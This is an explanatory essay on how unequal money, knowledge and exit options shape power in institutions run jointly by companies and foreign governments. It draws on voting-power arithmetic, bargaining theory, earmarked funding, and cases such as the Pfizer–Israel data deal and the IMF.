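# Power asymmetry in bodies governed jointly by companies and foreign governments

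## Unequal partners in a shared institution: the basic ideas

A jointly governed body is an institution whose main decisions need the agreement or votes of two or more independent partners. One example is a laboratory that a company runs with a foreign government. The partners often differ greatly in wealth, knowledge and how easily they could leave, and equal votes do not cancel those differences.

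Suppose that a maker of medical scanners and a foreign health ministry set up a centre to test the scanners for safety. Each side appoints four of the eight directors, and the board can act only by majority, so the two have equal formal power. But the company owns the scanners, decides which ones to send for testing, and pays the engineers. If the ministry's directors become troublesome, the company can close the centre and go on selling in forty other countries. The ministry can block any board decision it dislikes, but it would struggle to get the newest scanner tested against the company's wishes.

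The company is the stronger partner here, in the sense that it loses less if cooperation fails. The partner with less to lose is usually the one with more money, knowledge or alternatives, but size alone does not determine which partner is stronger. In *Rational Design*, the closing article of a research project on why international institutions differ so much in form, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) adopt two contributors' view that power is "relational and issue specific", meaning that it depends on how vulnerable others are to the resources a state controls. Their example is North Korea's nuclear programme. The country traded so little with the rest of the world that sanctions could not hurt it much, and the far more powerful United States ended up rewarding it with nuclear reactors.

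### Forms of joint body

Partnerships differ in how closely they bind the partners. The closest form is a single body with a joint board, like the scanner centre. If the partners hold equal numbers of seats or votes, this is called a parity board. Parallel sister organisations are separate legal bodies in different countries that have the same mission and are linked by an agreement, shared staff or overlapping boards. In a network of national bodies, each government keeps its own institution and the members agree on common work. The loosest form is a contract, sometimes with a joint oversight committee.

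The Israeli Ministry of Health and Pfizer's *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement* (2021) shows that power between a company and a foreign government can depend heavily on terms other than the division of seats. Under the agreement, the two sides studied how well Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine worked across a whole population. Every week the ministry sent Pfizer counts of cases, hospital admissions, deaths and vaccinations, broken down by age and other characteristics. In return, Israel got priority in deliveries, according to Globes' *Israel publishes Pfizer vaccine data deal details*. Pfizer had to share its own analyses with the ministry so that the two could finalise them together. If they could not agree on a publication, a representative of each would discuss the dispute in good faith. Taken alone, these terms look even-handed.

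Other clauses favour Pfizer. The company passed on information from other countries according to its own "reasonable determination", and it did not have to return or destroy the Israeli data after the agreement ended. The ministry could still analyse and publish its data independently, and it took on no duty to approve or buy anything from Pfizer. Both sides stated that they were neither partners nor a joint venture, and each employed its own staff. The arrangement is therefore a borderline case of joint government, because the two sides made decisions about the analysis together but hardly formed a shared institution.

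### Four sources of inequality

Money is the most visible source of unequal power. The partner that pays for the staff and the building can threaten to stop paying, which gives a partner that depends on the money a reason to go along with the payer's wishes. Knowledge is a less visible source. In a body run jointly by a scanner company and a government ministry, for example, the company knows which components tend to fail, and the ministry's directors may be voting on a test plan whose gaps only the company's engineers could spot.

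A government can have expertise in a technology without having the equipment it needs to examine. For example, a ministry could hire the best scanner engineers in the world and still have no scanner to test. In Britain, the centre that evaluated the security of Huawei's equipment belonged to Huawei's UK company, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015).

The last source is the outside option, meaning what a partner can get if it refuses the deal or leaves the body. The scanner company's outside option is its income from the forty other countries, and the ministry's is perhaps a rival manufacturer or an independent laboratory.

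These sources need not all favour the same side. In the vaccine agreement, Israel was the paying customer, and it had the health records of a whole country, which Pfizer wanted. Pfizer had the vaccine and had seen the data from elsewhere. A supplier can withhold future deliveries, but a ministry cannot take back data it has already shared if the company has the right to keep it. Anyone trying to balance power in a joint body has to identify which source is causing the imbalance, because a grant to the poorer partner relieves a shortage of money but does not change who holds assets such as data or vaccines.

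### Formal and informal control

Formal control comes from written rules on voting, vetoes, appointments and exit. A partner has informal control when the others go along with it because they depend on something it could stop providing, regardless of what the rules allow them to do.

Economists draw a similar distinction. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their theory, the structure of information determines who has real authority. A manager who has the right to choose between two projects but knows nothing about either will probably approve the one an informed subordinate recommends. Their model concerns superiors and subordinates, so it applies to two independent partners only by analogy. The analogy seems fair for differences in knowledge, but it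 is less useful for differences in money or the freedom to leave, since a well-informed partner may still have no choice.

Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011), a study of international organisations, argues that a state with an attractive alternative to membership cannot credibly promise to obey rules that hurt it on matters it cares about intensely, because everyone knows it could leave. Institutions therefore develop informal procedures that accommodate such states to keep them in. Stone asks how the United States controls the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, with only 17 per cent of the votes. His answer is that the formal rules apply in ordinary times, but informal power takes over when the stakes are high. If he is right, years of uneventful votes on a joint board are weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

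In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone argues that formal rules generally protect weak states, while the informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve powerful ones. But when powerful states abuse their informal privileges, they undermine the legitimacy and usefulness of an organisation they wanted.

Koremenos and colleagues found only thin support for the idea that control of an institution becomes more unequal as contributions to it do. Only one of the eight studies in their project addressed the idea, and its support was modest. That study concerned the European Payments Union, a post-war arrangement for settling trade debts. The United States supplied the hard currency and wanted a managing board with real power over European economic policy. It got majority voting on the board, but the European governments got limits on the board's authority, and each could veto the board's decisions in a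 separate organisation. Washington also had influence outside the voting rules, through aid programmes with conditions attached.

Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, argues that powerful founders may also leave terms vague for political reasons, so that members who lose from an arrangement can soften it later and have less reason to attack it. On this account, the weaker side does benefit from informality, but mostly because it makes staying in more comfortable.

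### A worked example: dividing a gain of 100

Bargaining theory can quantify the outside option, which is what a partner would have without a deal. In a simple example, two partners can produce 100 by working together, and each can veto any division of it. The best-known prediction, the Nash bargaining solution, is that they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, where each partner's gain is its share minus its outside option.

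If neither partner has anything without a deal, each gets 50. The split changes if the stronger partner can get 40 elsewhere while the weaker still gets nothing. If the stronger takes a share *x*, the product of their gains is (*x* − 40) × (100 − *x*), which peaks at 30 × 30 = 900 when *x* is 70. The stronger partner therefore gets the 40 it could have had anyway plus half of the remaining 60, and the split is 70 to 30. Both partners still have a veto, but if the weaker one uses it, it gets nothing instead of 30.

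Under the same rule, the weaker partner could increase its share by finding a better alternative to the partnership. If it finds one worth 20, the surplus to be shared falls to 40 and the split becomes 60 to 40. Each extra point its alternative is worth raises its share by half a point, without any change to the voting rules.

However, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complain that economists often put outside options into Nash's formula "naively". When they analysed bargaining as a sequence of strategic moves, an outside option made no difference unless the bargainer would really leave to take it. In their experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional one. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with the sale of a house. If the buyer and seller would otherwise agree on £60,000, a rival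 offer of £59,000 gains the seller nothing, because the buyer knows she would not take it, but the buyer would have to match a rival offer of £65,000 to get the house.

By that reasoning, a partner who would otherwise get 50 cannot credibly threaten to leave for an alternative worth 40, so the split stays even. The split is 70 to 30 only if the 40 is what the stronger partner receives when talks collapse for reasons outside anyone's control. The table compares the two readings, with the weaker partner's alternative at zero throughout.

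| Value of the stronger partner's alternative | Its share if it receives the alternative when talks collapse | Its share if it must choose to leave to get the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Which column fits a joint body depends on what happens during a deadlock. Muthoo calls what a party receives while the disagreement lasts its "inside option", and a larger one also strengthens its bargaining position. A scanner company that keeps selling everywhere while the board argues already has its alternative without leaving, so its share is nearer to 70 than to 50. If the company would have to give up the ministry's market for good to collect its 40, its threat to leave is not credible, and the ministry's directors can ignore it.

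The example assumes that both partners know all the relevant values, are equally patient and are equally willing to take risks. If any of these assumptions is dropped, the split changes. In Muthoo's account, the more patient side gets more, as does the side that minds risk less. He suspects that this is why rich countries often do better than poor ones in trade talks, but he offers this as an application of the theory and gives no measurements to support it. Koremenos and colleagues are not persuaded that patience is a good stand-in for power. Private information may also prevent a deal that would have suited both sides, as when a seller knows that her house is sound but the buyer cannot check.

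Muthoo also describes a tactic that can help an otherwise weak partner. A negotiator who would be badly damaged by backing down, such as a minority government that has made a public promise, can get more from the other side, which knows that the negotiator cannot easily give way. If both sides use this tactic, they may reach no agreement.

The example still leaves out where the gain of 100 comes from and who decided that this was what to divide. Neither side in it cares about fairness or expects to deal with the other again. But a joint body makes many decisions over years, and a partner that accepts 30 today may have less money or expertise of its own in the next bargain.

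### When one partner is a company

When two governments share a body, each has a territory it cannot leave and a public to answer to. A company answers to its owners and to its home state, the country where it is based and whose orders it must obey. That state may influence the joint body even without a seat on its board. The vaccine agreement required both sides to comply with applicable trade-control laws, which it defined as American export and sanctions rules, listed first, along with European and United Nations measures. A change in the law that made important obligations illegal was among the grounds for ending the agreement. The Israeli ministry had therefore agreed to work within limits that the American government could change, though the trade-control definition may never have come into play.

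Such limits can shift quickly. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on international AI governance, that the Biden administration adopted export controls in January 2025 on the weights of certain advanced AI models (the numbers that make up a trained system). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips. A foreign partner of an American AI company would have had no vote on these decisions.

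A company can also withhold its product or move, and Chesterman notes that firms tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions. A government can pass laws or close its market, which no company can do. Threatening to shut out a supplier gives a very large economy a lot of leverage, but probably gives rather little to a small one that badly wants the product. So the company is not always the stronger partner, and the balance of power can differ between two governments dealing with the same firm.

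These problems all arise in AI evaluation bodies. Their staff test what an AI model can do and how it might cause harm, for instance by having it look for security flaws in software, and report the results to the developer, a government or the public. Governments want such tests because, as Chesterman puts it, a few private firms in a few countries make many of the most consequential decisions about advanced AI. Most states therefore have to deal with models built abroad, which they can examine closely only if the developer grants access. Companies also have reasons to take part, since governments control markets and strategic inputs and can offer outside expertise in return.

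## Board seats, vetoes and the right to leave

The founding agreement of a joint body normally sets out how many votes each partner has, how many votes a decision needs and how a partner may leave. Negotiators argue hard over these clauses, perhaps because anyone can read them and count the seats. But the count can mislead, because a partner with thirty votes out of a hundred may have no more power over decisions than it would with twenty. The value of a veto also depends heavily on what the other partner can do without the board.

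### The main voting rules

Under unanimity, every member must agree, so each has a veto. Majority voting gives each member one vote, sometimes with a higher threshold such as two-thirds. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, often in proportion to what they pay in or how much they trade. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 45 per cent of intergovernmental bodies in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. Forethought calls the overview a rough note and says much of it came from conversations with language models, so it is more reliable on the general pattern than on legal detail.

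Requiring unanimity makes states more willing to join, because they cannot be outvoted, but it slows decisions. Majority voting is quicker, but states that expect to be in the minority are warier of it. Many organisations use both rules. ITER, the international project to develop fusion power, gives the European Union about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member more than about 10 per cent. But the Union's extra votes give it no advantage on the budget, the admission of new members or the choice of director-general, which all require unanimity.

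Bodies with two partners mostly make decisions by consent. For example, *Administrative and Institutional Provisions* (2025), a trade-agreement chapter from India's Department of Commerce, lets a joint committee issue binding interpretations of the agreement but requires it to decide "by mutual agreement". A board with equal seats for each side also needs both sides' consent if each side's directors vote together, because neither side has a majority.

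Some boards reserve seats or votes for groups of members. At the IMF, the largest members each have their own director, while smaller countries form groups that each elect one director to cast all their votes. The World Bank has a similar system, and its directors cannot split their votes, so a country that loses an argument within its group has its votes cast for the other side.

The World Bank's investment insurance agency adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. This helps developing countries when they vote together, but gives no single country a veto. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, goes further. According to Forethought, substantive decisions in its council need two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each of several chambers, so a single chamber can block a decision that most members want.

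### Why 30 votes can be worth no more than 20

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the winning groups in which that member is decisive, meaning the group would lose without it.

Suppose that three members hold 50, 30 and 20 votes, and that a decision needs more than 50. The largest member can win with either or both of the others, but the two smaller members cannot win without it because they have exactly 50 votes between them. That makes three winning groups, and the largest member is decisive in all of them. Each smaller member is decisive only when it and the largest member are the whole group. If all three vote together, the decision would still pass if one of the smaller members left. Counting the groups in which each member is decisive gives scores of 3, 1 and 1. If votes are proportional to contributions, the member with 30 votes has contributed 50% more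 than the member with 20 but is decisive no more often.

Shifting a single vote can transform the result, as the table shows.

| Votes of the three members | Votes needed | Times each member is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 31, 20 | more than 50 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 50, 30, 20 | more than 50 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 51, 29, 20 | more than 50 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | all 100 | 1, 1, 1 |

When three members share 100 votes and decide by simple majority, a largest member with 49 votes has no more power than the smallest, because any two members can form a majority. With 51 votes, it can decide everything alone. If decisions must be unanimous, all three have equal power, however many votes each holds.

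A member's power to block decisions depends as much on the voting threshold as on its share of the votes. The United States can block amendments to the IMF's rules and changes to members' shares with 17 per cent of the votes, because these decisions need 85 per cent and the other members together hold only 83. Forethought notes that no other country can block these decisions alone.

A chair's casting vote, which breaks ties, can have a still larger effect on a parity board. If the chair of the scanner centre's board comes from the company and has the casting vote, the company's four directors can force a tie on any vote and then win it. The ministry still holds half the seats but can never change the outcome. Rotating the chair would give each partner control in turn. If the partners instead add a ninth director who belongs to neither side, any two of the three (company, ministry and outsider)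 can form a majority, so the outsider's one vote has as much power as either partner's four. The clause on who appoints that director may then matter more than the rest of the voting rules.

The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. In the row with 49, 31 and 20 votes, the smallest member scores as well as the others, but if the two larger members always vote together, its vote never changes the result. The index also measures power only over proposals put to the board and does not account for threats to leave.

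### Who gains from deadlock

A board with equal seats for each partner and no tie-breaking vote can deadlock. The partner that does better during the deadlock then has the advantage, as in Muthoo's account of inside options.

Suppose the scanner centre's directors disagree about a thorough safety test on a new model. The test would cost the company 5 in delays and repairs, and the ministry values it at 8. If the company can keep selling the scanner while the board argues, it loses nothing when its directors vote against the test. The ministry would have to offer the company something worth at least 5 to change their minds. Now suppose the board has the same seats and vetoes, but the law forbids sales until it issues a certificate, and losing those sales would cost the company 20. The company's directors will accept the test, because it costs less than the lost sales.

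A company with a product already on the market can often wait out a deadlock, and so can a ministry with the power to withhold a licence.

Governments can also use deadlock against each other. *Joint Bodies in Preferential Trade Agreements*, a draft study by Dür and Gastinger, finds that 95 per cent of trade agreements set up a committee of officials from each side to oversee them. These committees generally decide by consensus, so a government that no longer likes an agreement can cause deadlock by refusing to negotiate or by bargaining exceptionally hard. Dür and Gastinger think that this achieves much the same as formal withdrawal with less trouble. It worsens the government's access to the other side's market, but a government that depends on protectionist voters or firms may accept that.

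Partners can agree in advance on how to resolve a deadlock, for example by referring the dispute to an arbitrator or to more senior people on each side, though the senior people may also fail to agree. In the early years of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, important decisions needed the votes of the United States plus a further 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over at least some of the Europeans. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get from other members. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision for two months, but could not stop it if enough of those members sided with the United States.

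### The right to leave

An exit clause gives a member the legal right to withdraw, usually after a period of notice. In *Insuring the Weak* (2024), Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that these clauses help persuade weak states to join organisations that powerful states will dominate. In their view, a veto can serve the same purpose, so weak states need only one of the two.

An earlier working paper by the three, also called *Insuring the weak*, contains a model that shows how the two safeguards differ. It divides members into a core, which can outvote the rest, and the weak. After the organisation forms, the core can propose new policies that benefit it at the weak members' expense. Suppose, for illustration, that membership is initially worth 30 to the core and 20 to the weak, and that the weak would lose 15 through broken arrangements and damaged reputation if they left without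 a legal right to do so.

| Safeguard for the weak | Most the core can take from them | Weak members end with | Core ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | −15 | 65 |
| Free right to leave | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Veto | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Without a safeguard, weak members would accept losing 35, because leaving would put them at −15 anyway. They foresee this and refuse to join. A free exit limits the core to taking 20, their whole gain from membership, and a veto prevents it from taking anything.

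The exit right therefore persuades the weak to join but leaves them no better off than if they had stayed out. If the core writes the rules, it will offer an exit clause because it gives up less that way than by granting a veto, which the weak would prefer. Daßler and colleagues acknowledge that this result is more extreme than what happens in practice, where norms of fairness and uncertainty about when others will leave usually restrain the core. The model also assumes that leaving carries no penalty. If the weak faced a penalty of 5 for leaving even with the clause, they would end with −5 and would again refuse to join.

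The pattern in founding treaties fits the argument fairly well. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler and colleagues' summary of their research, reports exit clauses in 41 per cent of treaties that require unanimity (39 of 94), 57 per cent of those with one-state-one-vote majorities (70 of 122) and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes (37 of 48). The counts come from the working paper, which combines two existing datasets on organisations founded up to 2014. Exit clauses were also more common where the founders differed more in material power, measured by population, industry and military strength. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of an exit clause was about 40 per cent under unanimity and almost 70 per cent under the other rules, though the full comparison covers only 171 organisations.

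The theory leaves much unexplained. Of the 170 organisations without unanimity, 63 also had no exit clause, yet states still joined them. The model allows for this where a member could gain a lot by quitting while the others kept complying. The researchers tested for this effect, using enforcement powers as a sign of the problem, but found no detectable difference. They do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at once.

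The 1944 negotiations that created the IMF provide some direct evidence that smaller members value the right to leave as protection against larger ones. Smaller countries worried about what the members with the most votes might do later, and an adviser to the US State Department argued that their freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger nations. Poland, Cuba and Indonesia all withdrew within about twenty years. Even a withdrawal clause that nobody uses may restrain the majority, because a majority that expects a walkout has a reason to hold back.

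The terms of an exit clause can also protect those who stay. A state must give a year's notice to leave the International Criminal Court, though it can leave at once if other members outvote it on certain amendments. Leaving does not release it from cases already under way. A ministry could similarly insist that a departing company finish tests already in progress and hand over the results.

Evidence about states applies only partly to a body with two partners. The IMF survives if a small country leaves, but the scanner centre closes if either the company or the ministry leaves. Each partner's right to leave is a right to end the arrangement, and it is most valuable to the partner that needs the arrangement least. Giving both sides the same exit clause may therefore strengthen the company.

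### Whether unequal power produces unequal rules

In *Asymmetric design rules, voting, and power*, Koremenos (2016) tested whether powerful partners write their power into the rules, using a sample of international agreements and a closer study of three cases. She argues that the design of agreements only partly reflects power, so voting clauses may not be a reliable guide to who is in charge. She adds that if the rules always matched the balance of power, it would be hard to argue that law restrains powerful states at all. Where the rules are more equal than the partners, Stone's account of informal control suggests that the stronger partner may exercise its power outside the rules.

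Exit clauses protected weaker founders more when the founders were more unequal, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the strong dictated every term. But the weak may have needed that protection only because the strong had already secured more of the votes.

Powerful partners can also keep the joint body weak without changing its voting rules. Dür and Gastinger examined 665 trade agreements signed between 1948 and 2020 and scored the strength of each agreement's joint body. A body scored higher if, for example, it met at ministerial level or at least once a year, could take decisions and set up subcommittees, or had to meet when one party asked. Among the 569 agreements with enough data for the main analysis, those with a larger gap between the biggest and smallest economies tended to have weaker joint bodies.

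Dür and Gastinger estimate a modest effect: a gap ten times as large lowers the score by about 0.09 on a scale of about 3.3 points. The difference was far larger for market opening, with much stronger bodies in agreements that went further. Larger differences in income per head were weakly associated with stronger bodies, so the relevant inequality seems to be in the size of the economies rather than their wealth. The study is mainly about democracy, which was associated with stronger bodies among partners of similar size but made no visible difference among very unequal ones. The figures come from a draft that they were still revising.

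They suggest that a large economy has other ways to get what it wants, and probably secured most of it in the treaty text. It may also see little point in spending officials' time on a minor trading partner. They admit that one could argue the opposite, since free bargaining between governments in a committee gives the stronger one plenty of room to use its power. The results support their explanation, at least on average.

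A joint body may be able to do little more than hold discussions. IISD's *Committees in International Investment Agreements* (2026) describes the committees that American trade and investment framework agreements have set up since 1989, which typically meet about once a year to discuss trade and investment. Vietnamese officials sit on one of these committees as the Americans' equals, but that does not give Vietnam much control over American trade policy.

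### When the stronger partner can act outside the body

A veto protects a weaker partner only from decisions that the joint body alone can make, although the usual argument for it is that nothing can then happen against that partner's will. For example, a ministry that runs a scanner-testing centre with a company can stop the centre from testing on the ministry's patients or using its hospital records, because the company cannot get those anywhere else. But the ministry cannot stop the company from launching an untested scanner in forty other countries.

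Schneider (2011), in *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, found a similar contrast in the European Union. She argues that routine bargaining over who gets what depends more on political and economic leverage than on the formal rules, and that weak states do badly in it. They do better when the Union wants to admit new members, because they can threaten to block the accession talks. This is probably because the larger members cannot enlarge the Union without going through it.

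Sometimes the stronger partner could do the practical work alone but wants something only a joint body can provide. The United States could have built a satellite system without Intelsat. According to Forethought, it wanted the public-relations benefits of an international organisation and gave up some control to get them. The other members' votes gave them some leverage because they could withhold those benefits. That leverage was limited, since the United States could have gone ahead alone if it thought it had to give up too much control.

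A weaker partner can try to strengthen its veto by negotiating a founding agreement that limits what the other partner may do outside the joint body. The company might promise not to sell a new scanner in the ministry's country until the centre has tested it, or to pay a penalty if it leaves early. The veto would then cover something the company cares about. But the company has to agree to these terms, and the more easily it could manage without the centre, the less reason it has to agree.

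If the weaker members demand too much, the stronger one may never join. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority in 1994 because the other members would not accept weighted voting. The chambers of the Authority's council can still block each other, but their votes do not bind a country outside the Authority.

Powerful members also use vetoes and exit clauses. Daßler and colleagues warn that Western states use these safeguards for extortion or sabotage as they lose control of the organisations they founded. Their treaty data cannot confirm this, because the data record what founders wrote, not how members later behaved. A strong state may not need an exit clause to leave. The working paper counts the World Health Organization's constitution as having no withdrawal clause, but President Trump decided to take the United States out anyway.

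Some proposed remedies would penalise powerful members for leaving, while others would give them more formal privileges so that they stay. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024) conclude from twelve case studies in *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation* that a dissatisfied power's ability to avoid unwanted decisions affects how it challenges an institution. In *Limiting liberal intrusion to save inclusion in the Liberal International Order*, which discusses the American withdrawals, they argue that states vital to solving global problems should have more of this ability. That might keep a powerful member from leaving, but it would also let that member block anything the weaker members joined the body to achieve.

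## How funding rules give control that votes do not show

A partner can gain control without winning any votes by deciding what its own money pays for. Suppose the scanner company and the health ministry still have four directors each on the board of their testing centre. The company offers a large grant that the centre must spend on testing the company's new models. The board can vote on everything else, but not on what the grant is for. A funder's right to say how the recipient may use its money is called earmarking.

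### From pledge to payment

A contribution starts as a pledge of a certain amount. The funder and the body then agree on terms, which may include an earmark. Next, somebody approves particular projects. Finally, the funder pays, often in instalments, and may stop before the last one.

The board's votes usually matter most when it approves projects. If a funder has earmarked the money, the board can reject a project it dislikes, but it must either spend the money on the funder's purpose or leave it unspent.

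Board votes have even less effect on whether a funder keeps paying. In 2014 the United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. The United States had paid $1 billion when President Trump halted payments in 2017, and the fund's board could not collect the rest.

A threat to stop paying is most serious for a body with only one funder, and many aid recipients seem to be in that position. *The Hidden Geometry of Global Aid*, a 2025 study of aid payments between organisations, found that 91 per cent of recipients in a large outer part of the network had a single identified funder. Some may have other funders that the data do not identify.

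### A worked example: equal votes and a budget of 10 million

Suppose the scanner centre has a budget of 10 million, with 8 million from the company and 2 million from the ministry. The company earmarks its whole contribution for testing new models, so the board can freely allocate only the other 2 million. If each side decides how half of that is spent, the company directs 9 million and the ministry 1 million, although they have equal votes.

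That calculation may overstate the company's influence, because the board might have spent much of the money on new models anyway. Suppose that without an earmark, the directors would compromise on 6 million for new models and 4 million for retesting scanners already in hospitals. The table shows what happens as the company's earmark grows, with the budget fixed at 10 million.

| Earmarked for new models | Left for the board to allocate | Spent on new models | Spent on retesting |
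|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

An earmark of up to 6 million changes nothing, because the board can spend more of its unrestricted money on retesting. An earmark of 8 million halves the retesting budget. The earmarked share of a budget is therefore only a rough guide to how much the funder has changed the board's spending.

*Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) models a more general case, in which several donors give to particular services and a budget authority divides its own money among all the services. How much a gift adds to a service's budget depends on how the authority responds. Donors may therefore want the authority to promise not to cut its existing spending on their chosen service. But even if the authority keeps that promise, the service can receive less than if all the gifts had gone into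 a common fund.

The scanner example assumes that the board can move its free money easily. If the 2 million also has to cover rent and salaries, almost nothing may be left to move. The example also assumes that the ministry's directors bargain as hard as before, which is doubtful when the other side supplies four-fifths of the budget.

### Earmarking as a substitute for votes

Graham and Serdaru (2020) argue in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* that funding rules matter as much as weighted voting to powerful states that want to control an international organisation. States that cannot get extra votes can seek permissive earmarking rules instead.

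Whether rich countries get weighted votes or a say over how their contributions are used depends, in this account, on what members consider a fair way to share votes. Development banks tend to follow shareholder norms, under which influence should match financial contributions, so weighted votes are acceptable there. The United Nations system has strong norms of political and legal equality among states, so a rich country would struggle to get weighted votes in a UN fund, but it may get a say over how the fund uses its contribution.

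Graham and Serdaru looked for this pattern among international institutions that finance climate projects. Institutions associated with development banks use weighted votes, while wealthy states in the UN system pursued permissive earmarking rules.

The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, mixes the two approaches to voting. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank. When governments restructured it in 1994, developing countries wanted something closer to the UN's system of equal votes, while donors preferred the Bank's system. They compromised on a double majority. The facility's council normally decides by consensus, but if that fails, a proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of countries that together have made 60 per cent of the contributions.

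Donors responsible for more than 40 per cent of the money can therefore block a proposal that every other country supports. But they cannot pass one without support from developing countries, which can also block a proposal if they make up more than 40 per cent of the participants.

The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up under the UN climate convention, is closer to the UN model. Its board has 24 seats, half for developed countries and half for developing ones, and contributions do not buy extra seats. But Graham and Serdaru argue that if a fund's rules permit earmarking, donors can influence where the money goes even when developing countries appear to have equal influence on the board.

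The evidence fits the argument well, but it all comes from one policy field. An institution's links to a development bank or to the UN may shape many of its rules at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of voting norms. Donors can also choose which institution to fund, and may avoid those whose rules they dislike. And a rule that permits earmarking does not show how much donors earmark.

### World Bank trust funds

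The largest contributors to the World Bank already have the most votes, yet donors also put money into trust funds there, which the Bank manages separately from its own capital for purposes agreed with the donors. This suggests that earmarks and weighted votes are not perfect substitutes. The concern is that trust funds give donors influence, as reflected in the title of Bernhard Reinsberg's article on the subject, *Trust Funds As a Lever of Influence at International Development Organizations* (2017).

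A trust fund can be useful to a donor with some votes but too few to get its way. A rich country with 2 per cent of the votes has little chance of redirecting the Bank's general lending, but it can pay for a programme on forests or girls' schooling that the Bank would otherwise have kept small. Even a large shareholder may prefer this to assembling a majority for each project. Votes and earmarks are therefore probably only partial substitutes, since votes help control the common budget and a trust fund lets a donor add its own programme.

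An extra programme that somebody else pays for can draw the Bank's staff, who have limited time, away from work the members chose together, though other members may see little harm in it. A donor may also count its trust fund payments towards what it would otherwise have given without conditions.

### Do aligned countries get more of the money?

If funders control an institution, we might expect their allies to receive more from it. Druschke and Nievas (2026) tested this using data on contributions, votes and spending at more than 60 international organisations in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a World Inequality Lab working paper. They report that around 70 per cent of World Bank and IMF money goes to countries aligned with the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies.

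To measure alignment, they counted the cooperation agreements that each developing country had signed with G7 members over the previous five years, on matters such as student exchanges, research and the environment. They classed the quarter of countries with the most agreements as aligned. For the UN, they used agreements with the five permanent members of the Security Council instead. The table gives their figures for 2010 to 2023. The World Bank has two rows because its main lending arm, the IBRD, serves middle-income and creditworthy poorer countries, while another arm, the IDA, serves the poorest.

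| Institution | Share of money going to aligned countries | Their share of developing countries' population | Their share of developing countries' GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, IBRD | 70% | 52% | 48% |
| World Bank, IDA | 51% | 37% | 16% |
| IMF | 67% | 6% | 3% |
| United Nations | 20% | 26% | 26% |

The IBRD's 70 per cent is less striking given that the aligned countries have about half the population. The IMF's figure looks far more lopsided, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the 6 per cent seems to cover only aligned countries that received IMF money, measured against all developing countries, including those that never borrowed. Since IMF lending follows crises, a few large loans could also produce a wide gap even if alignment had no influence.

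Druschke and Nievas also found that, allowing for the size of their economies and populations, countries with a defence alliance with a G7 member received about 80 per cent more lending from the IBRD and 177 per cent more from the IMF. They found no such link for the IDA or the UN.

Causation could still run the other way, because heavy borrowers may build closer ties with the lender's main shareholders, or governments may seek those ties in the hope of a loan. Economies more active abroad might both sign more agreements and borrow more. The pattern remained after adding controls for trade, investment and the quality of government, but factors not controlled for could still explain it.

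Druschke and Nievas also tested what happened when governments changed. When an aligned government left office after an election, IBRD lending fell by about 36 per cent relative to other changes of government, but this gap came from increases elsewhere, and lending to the formerly aligned countries hardly changed. A simpler before-and-after test, which they prefer, did show a fall of roughly 45 per cent after aligned governments lost power. There was no clear effect at the IMF. When they compared each country with its own past, closer ties also went with more UN money, which weakens the contrast between the UN and the banks. They describe their findings as systematic patterns, not as strictly causal.

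The study cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of votes, because contributions largely determine votes at the IMF and IBRD. The IDA, like the IBRD, is part of the World Bank, but it uses a formula based largely on performance, population and income per head to decide how much each country gets. IDA funding has no clear link with alignment, which suggests that a formula can limit what powerful members do with their influence.

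Donors can earmark their voluntary contributions to the UN, yet the main tests showed no tendency for UN money to go to aligned countries. Donors could be using earmarks to favour particular causes instead of particular governments, which would not show up in a study of which countries receive the money.

### Why contributors say they should steer

Contributors have a serious argument for control. Governments have to justify their spending to taxpayers, and companies to shareholders. A partner that spends someone else's money may be less careful with it. If contributors have no say, they may give less.

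The scanner example partly supports this argument. If the company withdrew its 8 million, the centre would have only the ministry's 2 million. It could spend that on retesting, which receives the same amount when the company earmarks its whole grant. Compared with no grant, the earmarked grant leaves the ministry no worse off and pays for tests on new models. It looks harmful only when compared with a grant of the same size that the board could spend freely.

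Druschke and Nievas answer with an analogy to national democracy, where people who pay more tax do not get more votes. Sweden once linked votes to tax payments, property and income, and in some municipalities before 1911 a single voter had more than half the total. Druschke and Nievas add that richer members pay less for their influence relative to their means. One per cent of IMF votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as large a share of GDP as it costs the richest fifth.

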